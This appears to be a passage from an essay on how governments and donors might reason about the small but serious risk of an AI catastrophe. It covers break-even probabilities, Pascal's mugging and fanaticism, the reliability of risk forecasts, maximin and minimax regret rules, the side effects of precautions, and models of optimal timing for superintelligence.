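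The formula can include this by letting f fall over time. Suppose a $100 trillion catastrophe has a 2% chance, and spending $100 billion now would avert a tenth of the loss. Preparing now has an expected benefit of $200 billion, or $100 billion after costs. A government that waits for a reliable warning pays only in the 2% of cases where the catastrophe is coming.

| Fraction averted by preparing after the warning | Expected net benefit of waiting | Expected net benefit of preparing now |
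|---|---|---|
| 10%, as much as before | $198 billion | $100 billion |
| 5.1% | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 2% | $38 billion | $100 billion |
| None | None | $100 billion |

Waiting is better only if late preparation works more than about half as well as early preparation. People can wait for a warning before stockpiling food if the shops will still be open, but they have to install sprinklers before a fire starts.

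Jones's results show the same effect. When the risk is 20 years away, the best policy costs 10.2% of GDP a year and lowers a 1% risk to 0.62%. When the risk is five years away, the best policy costs 16.9% a year and lowers it only to 0.78%. Society spends more each year and ends up less safe because it has fewer years to reduce the risk.

Waiting also works only if a warning arrives in time, and with AI it may not. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's position years ahead, but measurements of AI progress cannot yet show whether it will soon level off. Proof that it won't level off below superintelligence may come only when a company has built a superintelligence. Researchers take years to train and new laws often take years to pass, while METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months. Preparation that takes years therefore has to begin while the danger is still in doubt. The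 case for starting now is much weaker for work that a government could finish in weeks, especially if acting early could do harm.

### A sceptic who would still prepare

Dan Williams, a philosopher who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, accepted much of this reasoning in November 2026. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes the view he doubts as three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards.

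He calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, and he does not confidently predict that progress is about to stop. One reason for his doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the largest and fastest change in human history needs extraordinary evidence.

But Williams knows of no sceptical argument that settles the matter. Sceptics must therefore allow that the other side might be right, a possibility he writes should "weigh heavily on collective decision making". A good sceptical argument lowers p, but only a conclusive one would bring it to zero. A sceptic who gives the three claims a 5% chance of being true, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they are, has a p of 0.5%. In the $100 trillion example, that justifies spending up to $50 billion on a programme that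 would avert a tenth of the loss.

Williams adds that the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. AI may automate research more slowly than enthusiasts expect, and the resulting systems may be more uneven and less powerful. Slower change would leave more time, so less of the preparation would have to start immediately. But many preparations would still be useful, and the probability of needing them would be much higher than 5%.

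## Do very small probabilities break the argument?

In the break-even formula, a large enough loss can make up for any probability, however small. If a 0.5% chance of catastrophe can justify spending $50 billion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of something far worse might justify the same spending. Critics worry that this reasoning would let anyone justify any demand with a frightening enough story.

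### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the worry in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The carets are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger.

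The stranger is almost certainly lying, but with a number this large, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth matters. In one formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, a hypothesis becomes half as likely with each extra binary digit in its description. A hypothesis that takes 1,000 binary digits to describe has a probability of about one in 10^301. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability still leaves an unimaginably large number. By adding a few symbols, the stranger can make his threat enormously worse while hardly making it less likely.

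Yudkowsky would not pay, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why. Refusing might be as likely to save those people as paying, but this resolves the problem only if the two chances are exactly equal. Any difference between them, multiplied by 3^^^^3 lives, outweighs everything else. He was partly worried that an AI strictly following the calculation might pay, whereas a person would laugh and walk away.

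Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with smaller numbers. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal life makes it worth believing in God. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is 100 days, minus the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

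Pascal is more careful earlier in the conversation, when he gives the mugger perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres and a much lower chance of repaying 20,000. He loses his wallet only after he names a single probability for any promise, however large, which lets the mugger choose a payoff big enough to outweigh it.

### Fifty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) reaches this problem through a series of trades that each look sensible, without relying on magic or a dishonest stranger. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each later trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

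| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade seems much better than keeping the ticket you have, but if you accept them all, you will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways out:

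- Accept fanaticism, and agree that the last ticket really is better than a certain year of life.
- Refuse a trade somewhere along the way, even though it offers a vastly larger payoff for a tiny extra risk.
- Deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas find all three hard to accept. They say little about the last and focus on the other two, which they call recklessness and timidity. The same choice arises for disasters. As Jeffrey Sanford Russell puts it, fanaticism also implies that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

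### Ignoring the smallest chances

The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, people will take bets that almost always lose and needlessly end up "poor and on death's door", since we each live only once, and not for long enough to expect such bets to pay off.

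Ignoring very small probabilities requires a cut-off. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. But suppose a worker faces a one in 20,000 chance of a fatal accident every day. Each day's risk is below Buffon's cut-off, so the worker ignores it, even though he has a 42% chance of being killed over 30 years. He would have taken precautions if he had treated the 30 years as one decision.

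Dividing outcomes finely raises the same difficulty as dividing time into days. Someone with a 50% chance of ten happy years could live them in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off, so the rule would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas consider ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the unlikely extremes at either end. But then a chance just above the cut-off of creating one good life is at least as good as a chance just below it of creating 10^80 good lives. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that precise versions of the rule, including this one, lead either to fanatical conclusions or to circular preferences.

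The rule also makes people indifferent to real improvements. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who ignores a risk has no reason to prefer a much smaller risk or to care whether the disaster would be much worse.

### Limiting how good an outcome can be

Another way to refuse the devil is to say that there is a limit to how good any outcome can be, which economists call bounded utility. Once the ticket's value is near this limit, multiplying the years by ten adds almost nothing, so even a 0.1% risk is not worth taking.

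Beckstead and Thomas show that bounded utility can lead to odd choices even when no probability is small. Suppose the value of ten billion happy years is very close to the upper limit. One coin toss gives you ten billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. Another gives you 10^80 happy years for heads, but adds one second to the misery for tails. Someone with bounded utility could choose the first toss, giving up an even chance of a far longer life to avoid the risk of one more second of misery.

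If the limit applies to the world as a whole, the value of helping people also depends on events that have nothing to do with them. If there had been enough happiness in distant galaxies long ago, ending extreme poverty on Earth would be almost worthless. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to believe, because it implies that once a catastrophe is bad enough, further suffering barely matters.

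### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that we should accept the conclusion that everyone else tries to avoid. He imagines a donor choosing how to spend $2,000. Spending it on mosquito nets would certainly save one person from dying of malaria. Spending it on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, would have a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the far future. Wilkinson would fund the research, even if its chance of success were one in 10^100. He admits that this goes against his intuition, but notes that people are bad at judging small probabilities and thinks the alternatives are worse.

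One of Wilkinson's arguments concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, which ended more than 3,000 years ago. Suppose you reject fanaticism, so there is some long shot you don't prefer to a safe option. You want the whole of history to contain as much good as possible, and you are very unsure how good life was in the Indus Valley. Wilkinson shows that with the right kind of uncertainty, the long shot gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given total of good, and a higher chance of reaching some totals, so you should choose it. But if archaeologists then established exactly how good life had been there, you would stop preferring the long shot, whatever they found. You would be making a choice you already knew you would reject if you learned more.

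Fanaticism leads to strange behaviour too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain that nobody can create infinite value. It can build a utopia of finite value or keep looking for a way to create infinite value. Fanatics would probably devote nearly all their resources to the search, and they would never stop as long as any chance of success remained.

Since every option has serious drawbacks, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that the theory itself is at fault. He thinks it fails when values are huge, and that people can reasonably stop using it in those cases. This is sensible for the devil's ticket, but a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs to know whether the theory also fails for its own problem.

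### Doubting the estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questions the numbers that go into the calculation. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argues that people should adjust a rough estimate towards what they would have expected beforehand. One of his examples is a website that ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews with the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three perfect reviews gets 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70.

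He applies the same idea to the mugger, using mathematics worked out by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action is usually within about 1 unit of zero. Somebody claims that a particular action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its typical error is also X. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the action's value is:

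X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 unit is therefore worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. The more the mugger promises, the less reason there is to pay him. Karnofsky still wants to do as much good as possible, but he doesn't trust a formula full of guesses as a way to find the best way to do that.

The weak point is the bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible from the start. Toby Ord commented on the post that he agreed with adjusting estimates but thought a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, was the wrong shape for the mugger's case. A bell curve may also be wrong for catastrophes, since the worst wars and pandemics have killed far more people than typical ones.

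Karnofsky's advice is still useful for AI, especially for estimates of how much preparation would help. Suppose experience with government programmes suggests that they avert about 1% of a loss, give or take 1 percentage point, and an advocate estimates that a new one would avert 10%, give or take 3. The same method gives a combined estimate of 1.9%. For the $100 billion programme against a $100 trillion catastrophe, using 1.9% instead of 10% raises the break-even probability from 1% to about 5%. That would change many people's minds about the programme, but it falls far short of justifying dismissing the risk altogether.

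### How a 1% risk compares

A 1% chance is 100 trillion times as large as the chance Pascal assigned to his mugger keeping his promise. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, and argues that risks at least that likely should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes the use of the mugger's name for any argument with low odds and high stakes.

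Most of the forecasts of catastrophe described earlier are well above one in a million. Even the 0.12% from the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics is about a thousand times higher. Someone who accepted Buffon's cut-off of one in 10,000 would still have to take that risk seriously.

A small probability can still be a bad reason for a large sacrifice. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies giving up anything, however valuable, for a one-in-a-million chance of a payoff. Wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort and protects something of ordinary value, the wearer's life. The mugger, by contrast, can raise the stakes whenever his victim hesitates. A government that uses a fixed estimate of the loss will eventually reach a probability too low to justify the cost, as Jones's model does at about 0.24%. Its reasoning becomes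 fanatical only if it keeps raising that estimate to make up for a falling probability.

### The chance of making a difference

The probability of a catastrophe differs from the probability that a particular person or programme prevents it. Suppose a $100 billion programme would remove a tenth of the risk that a catastrophe kills all eight billion people alive. Someone gives the programme $5,000, which does as much good as any other $5,000 in its budget.

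| Risk of catastrophe | Chance that the programme prevents it | Chance that the donation does | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 billion | $1,250 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 billion | $12,500 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 billion | $125,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 trillion | $125 million |

If the risk is 0.1% or more, the programme easily passes the American agencies' test of $10 million per life. Even if the United States paid for everything and counted only its own citizens, the cost at a 0.1% risk would be about $3 million per life. At a risk of one in a million, the programme fails the test even if the government counts everyone on Earth. These calculations don't include future generations or rely on astronomical numbers.

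The donor's choice is harder because the odds of making a difference are far lower and the alternative is the best charity available rather than a road-safety rule. Wilkinson cites GiveWell's 2019 estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the death of a young child for about every $3,710 it received. At a 10% risk, the AI programme saves lives more cheaply than that. At 1%, malaria nets are more than three times as cost-effective, and at 0.1% about 34 times.

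A donor who believes the risk is 0.1% could still prefer the AI programme by counting future people. The number of people at stake would have to be about 34 times the present population, which means adding some 33 future generations of the same size. At a risk of one in a million, it would have to be about 34,000 times. The lower the donor's estimate of the risk, the more the case depends on a huge future population and the more it resembles the mugger's.

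The donor's poor odds do not by themselves make the gift foolish. If 20 million people each gave $5,000, they would pay for the whole programme. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, the programme has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing it. If each person declined to give because a single gift has only a one in 20 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, the programme would get nothing. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry compares this kind of work to voting. A single vote almost never decides a national election, but people don't regard a request to vote as a Pascal's mugging.

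However, acting together does not make success likely. Wilkinson replies to Monton that when many people take separate long shots for the good of the world, some will succeed. But donors to one AI programme all succeed or fail together. If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, there is a 99.9% chance that their money doesn't prevent one, usually because none was coming. A government can spread its spending across asteroids, pandemics and AI, but it too gets only one chance to prevent each catastrophe that would end everything.

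A donor whose case relies on the far future also has to decide how small a probability is too small to act on. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He appeals to research on existential risk, rather than to magic, and to the minute chance that an everyday act changes the future of humanity. Someone who would fund AI safety at any probability, because so many people might live in the future, has no easy way to refuse him. A donor who sees a 10% risk can refuse, because they can justify the AI programme by counting only the people alive today.

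## What if the odds are unknown or the precautions do harm?

A 1% risk of an AI catastrophe is too high for the Pascal's mugger objection to apply, but a government that uses that figure should ask where it came from. If nobody can estimate the risk, the break-even formula can't be used, because it requires a value for p. The government should also consider the side effects of its precautions. A rule that delays new medicines or pushes AI research into secret military projects could cause more deaths than it prevents.

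### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They consider the ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate and conclude that none works for AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, but an estimate that rough is still good enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

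A tested theory can sometimes replace a reference class. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on technological progress and on what governments do, and no comparable theory exists for either.

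That leaves the forecaster's judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median was 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show who is right. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast separate mixtures of common and rare events, telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

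This overstates the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 500 events a 1% chance. If she is right, about five should happen. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will, so 500 forecasts would usually be enough to show that her estimates were too high. But her record on coups and earthquakes wouldn't show that she can judge superintelligence, so the argument rests mainly on the lack of a reference class.

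Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government can't legitimately restrict people's freedom without giving them reasons, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't count as a reason. This is a good argument against, say, banning companies from publishing their models because of a probability that no one can explain, but a much weaker one against funding research.

### Resilience, and the bet that remains

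Their alternative, set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, is for governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) lists four kinds of measure:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and policy capabilities that effective defences need
- measures that help however AI develops
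- measures that assume AI stays under human control

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep most people from getting dangerous AI. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. They admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because they would have to get better at ordinary policymaking.

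Many such measures are worth taking at any level of risk. Good backups protect a hospital from ordinary criminals as well as from AI hackers, and a measure justified by its everyday benefits alone has a break-even probability of zero. But measures that assume people stay in control of AI would avert little harm if people lost that control. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

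The same reader pointed out that people who oppose precautions also rely on uncertain odds. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a judgment about the odds of an unprecedented event. More generally, a government that turns down a programme with a break-even probability of 1% is acting as if the risk is below 1%, even if nobody has estimated it.

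The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses this reply in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who separated risk, where we know the odds, from uncertainty, where we don't. Milton Friedman rejected the distinction because we can treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Sunstein answers that someone could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. Both points seem right. A government can't avoid betting, but the probability implied by its bet isn't evidence that the bet is good.

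Estimating the odds still has advantages. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a useful part of policy discussions. They let people track who consistently predicts AI progress accurately. This helps more with forecasts of the pace of AI, where forecasters already have a record, than with forecasts of extinction.

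A single number can also hide how little someone knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University imagines a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. One in three is a reasonable guess at the chance of rolling a star, but depending on the hidden sides, the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn suggests asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the evidence against one. Policymakers should know whether an expert who says 25% has solid evidence on both sides or almost none on either.

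### Choosing without a single probability

As with the sprinklers, a rough range for the risk is often enough to decide. Only programmes whose break-even probability falls inside that range remain in dispute.

Other rules don't use probabilities. Suppose a government can choose to do nothing, prepare for advanced AI, or ban it, with the following results in trillions of dollars.

| Policy | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
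|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +50 | −100 | 100 |
| Prepare | +49 | −40 | 40 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Under the maximin rule, the government chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad, which is the ban. It would make the same choice even if safe AI were worth a hundred times as much, because the rule depends only on each policy's worst result.

Minimax regret accounts for lost benefits. A policy's regret is how far its result falls short of the best available result in the same situation. If AI is safe, the ban falls short by 50. If AI is dangerous, preparing falls short by 40, because a ban would have avoided the whole loss. Under this rule, the government picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is preparing.

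An odd weakness of this rule is that adding a policy nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose a fourth policy loses 60 if AI is safe and gains 20 if it is dangerous. Its largest regret is 110, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the best possible result with dangerous AI to 20, so the largest regret from preparing rises to 60. The largest regret from the ban is still 50, so under the rule the government should now switch to the ban, although the results of banning and preparing are the same as before.

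Comparing expected values gives a steadier answer. Preparing is the best of the three original policies at any probability of dangerous AI between 1.6% and 55%, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of thirty could support the same policy. The numbers are invented, but a wide middle range like this appears whenever preparation is cheap and fairly effective and leaves most of AI's benefits intact.

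### Sunstein's conditions

The philosopher John Rawls gave three conditions under which maximin makes sense: the odds are unknown, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

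Sunstein finds the condition about gains too demanding for most real decisions. If removing a possible catastrophe costs a dollar, of course we should pay, but removing the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health and wealth. In his version, maximin makes most sense when:

1. One option's worst case is much worse than the other's.
2. Neither option offers hugely greater gains.
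3. Avoiding the worst case doesn't itself cause very large losses.

In the table, preparing meets these conditions compared with doing nothing, because it improves the worst case by 60 and gives up 1. The ban fails to meet them because it gives up 50. Sunstein still allows strong protective measures, including against AI, when the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

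He had argued for such measures before. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he gave two reasons why governments may do too little: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits in the distant future. But in *Paralyzing Principle* he warned that there are risks on all sides, so a government that tried to take precautions against everything would have to rule out every option, including inaction. A ban on advanced AI, for instance, might remove a defence against the next pandemic.

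### When side effects reverse the answer

The earlier $100 billion programme would avert a tenth of a $100 trillion catastrophe, for a net benefit of $100 billion at a 2% risk. If it included safety rules that delayed new medicines by a year, and 50,000 people died as a result, this would add $500 billion to the cost at $10 million per life. The programme would then do more harm than good, because its break-even probability would rise from 1% to 6%.

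The rules could do more harm if they drive AI development to a less careful country. Suppose there is a 30% chance that this happens and raises the risk of catastrophe by half, and a 70% chance that the rules cut the risk by a tenth as planned. On average, the risk then rises by 8% of its original level (0.3 × 50% − 0.7 × 10%).

| Side effect | Net benefit at a 2% risk | Net benefit at a 10% risk |
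|---|---|---|
| None | +$100 billion | +$900 billion |
| Delayed medicines | −$400 billion | +$400 billion |
| Less careful developers | −$260 billion | −$900 billion |

A high enough risk of catastrophe can still justify the programme if its side effects do a fixed amount of harm. But if the programme makes the catastrophe more likely, a higher risk strengthens the case against it. Advocates overlook this second kind of harm when they answer every objection by stressing how dangerous AI is.

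*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects with less public oversight and make it easier for a small group to seize power. Enforcing a pause could require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes. Their probabilities are as hard to estimate as that of the catastrophe, so critics of AI forecasts shouldn't treat these outcomes as better established.

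A pause that comes too early can also reduce public trust and make a later pause less likely. Suppose that an early pause would avert a tenth of the $100 trillion loss when the risk is 1%, for an expected benefit of $100 billion. The same pause later, when the risk is 10%, would be worth $1 trillion. If the early pause looks pointless afterwards and cuts the chance of the later one from 80% to 50%, it costs about $300 billion in lost protection, three times its expected benefit. Astronomers avoided most of this problem with the asteroid 2024 YR4 because they asked almost nothing of the public while they checked.

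Money is limited too. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other very bad dangers, some of them 90% likely. If it follows maximin and spends heavily on even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the dangers that are 90% likely.

### Bostrom's case for moving fairly fast

Delay could have a very large cost if superintelligence would cure ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He counts only the interests of people already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately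 raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread because it compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When waiting is also possible and safety research lowers the risk each year, waiting is often the best choice. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for a range of cases.

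| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Suppose the initial risk is 20% and safety research halves it every year. Waiting 2.6 years cuts it to about 3%. Each person has about a 6% chance of dying of something else in that time, so the wait saves more lives than it loses. After that, another year of waiting would lose more lives than it saved. Waiting achieves little if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it very quickly.

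Bostrom adds that researchers will probably learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. In that version of the model, the best plan is usually to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

These results depend heavily on how much weight the model gives to future years and future people. When people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay at a 50% initial risk and 1% yearly progress goes from none to 29 years. Counting future generations would change the answer even more. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile for their sake if the delays make extinction less likely. In a comment on the 2026 paper, he writes that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for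 accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The model is also of little use for judging ordinary preparation, since safety research that delays nothing has none of the drawbacks Bostrom describes.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Before he made the safety-spending estimates described earlier, Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) when AI's benefits justify a risk of extinction. He assumes that AI raises living standards by 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and this multiple rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. On these assumptions, society should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches 10, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk.

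How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent by a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ.

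In a second model, the risk comes all at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

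When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because well-being has an upper limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people are then risking years of life to gain more years. Someone who expects only faster growth would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% if γ is 2, but only up to 1.9% if γ is 3. The median expert in the 2022 tournament estimated the risk at 3%, which this person would accept if γ is 2 and refuse if γ is 3.

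Jones offers the models to help explain the trade-off, not as a final judgment on AI. The models leave out the possibility of making AI safer first and, like his spending model, treat extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Tom Houlden extended the model to include pauses, and a 2025 correction to his analysis found that a pause is best in some cases.

Bostrom and Jones both treat medical advances as the main reason to accept a large risk from superintelligence. If less powerful AI could supply those advances first, there would be much less reason to hurry. Bostrom agrees that an early breakthrough against ageing, perhaps from specialised AI, could justify a much longer wait for superintelligence. A precaution that leaves medical AI alone therefore does far less harm than one that stops all AI development.

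### Different precautions need different evidence

The cost of a precaution also depends on whether a government can undo it. Suppose that a ban on advanced AI would avert half of a $100 trillion catastrophe and cost $1 trillion a year in lost benefits. If the ban achieves this in two years and the government then lifts it, the ban breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 4%. If the ban stays in place for 20 years with no further gain, the break-even probability is 40%. A $20 billion programme of safety research and emergency planning that averts a tenth of the loss breaks even at 0.2%.

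These thresholds are useful even when estimates are as scattered as those from 2022. The 0.2% threshold is below the median estimates of both experts and superforecasters, so the programme can be justified without a precise forecast. If it proves useless, the government can cancel it and lose only the money spent. The 4% threshold falls within the range where experts disagree, and the 40% threshold is far above most experts' estimates.

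Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That is reasonable when a ban would be hard to lift, but less so when the alternative is to build something nobody could shut down. Since a mistaken ban and a mistaken decision to build could both be permanent, it would be wrong to rule out a ban altogether. But anyone who proposes one on these grounds should be able to show either that the risk is in the tens of per cent or that the government will lift the ban once the reason for it has gone.

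## How can a plan allow for both a plateau and superintelligence?

A government has to choose an AI policy before it knows whether a plateau or superintelligence is coming. Suppose it can do nothing, spend $20 billion on safety research and emergency planning, or restrict AI so heavily that the country gives up $1 trillion in benefits. Assume that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, as in earlier examples, and that it has a 10% chance of happening if AI becomes superintelligent and no chance otherwise. The expected loss from superintelligence is then $10 trillion. Suppose the $20 billion programme would avert a tenth of that loss and the restrictions would avert half.

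| Policy | Cost if AI plateaus | Expected cost if superintelligence arrives | Average cost at a 1% chance of superintelligence | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | $0 | $10 trillion | **$100 billion** | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Cheap preparation | $20 billion | $9.02 trillion | $110 billion | **$920 billion** | $4.52 trillion |
| Heavy restraint | $1 trillion | $6 trillion | $1.05 trillion | $1.5 trillion | **$3.5 trillion** |

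Doing nothing is narrowly the best policy if the chance of superintelligence is 1%, cheap preparation is best at 10%, and heavy restraint is best at 50%. The best policy changes from doing nothing to cheap preparation at 2%, and from cheap preparation to heavy restraint at about 25%.

The figures are invented, and the one for restraint is the most disputable. Restraint would also delay whatever good a superintelligence might do. If the delay added $3 trillion to restraint's cost when superintelligence arrives, cheap preparation would be the better choice at 50% as well.

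In the table, the government also chooses once and pays for everything in advance. It can do better by choosing measures that are useful in both futures, or that take effect only when needed.

### Measures that help in both cases

If $15 billion of the $20 billion goes on measures that would pay for themselves even without superintelligence, such as hospital backups, the programme's net cost falls to $5 billion. The programme is then better than doing nothing if the chance of superintelligence is above 0.5%, rather than 2%.

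Mazarr and Agachi (2025) call such measures "no-regret" steps in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, written for RAND, an American research institute that advises the government. RAND made a similar case for resilience in 2026. If AI turns out fairly well, resilience mostly protects profit margins and competitive positions. If AI incidents spread through supply chains and infrastructure, resilience could decide whether an organisation or even a country survives.

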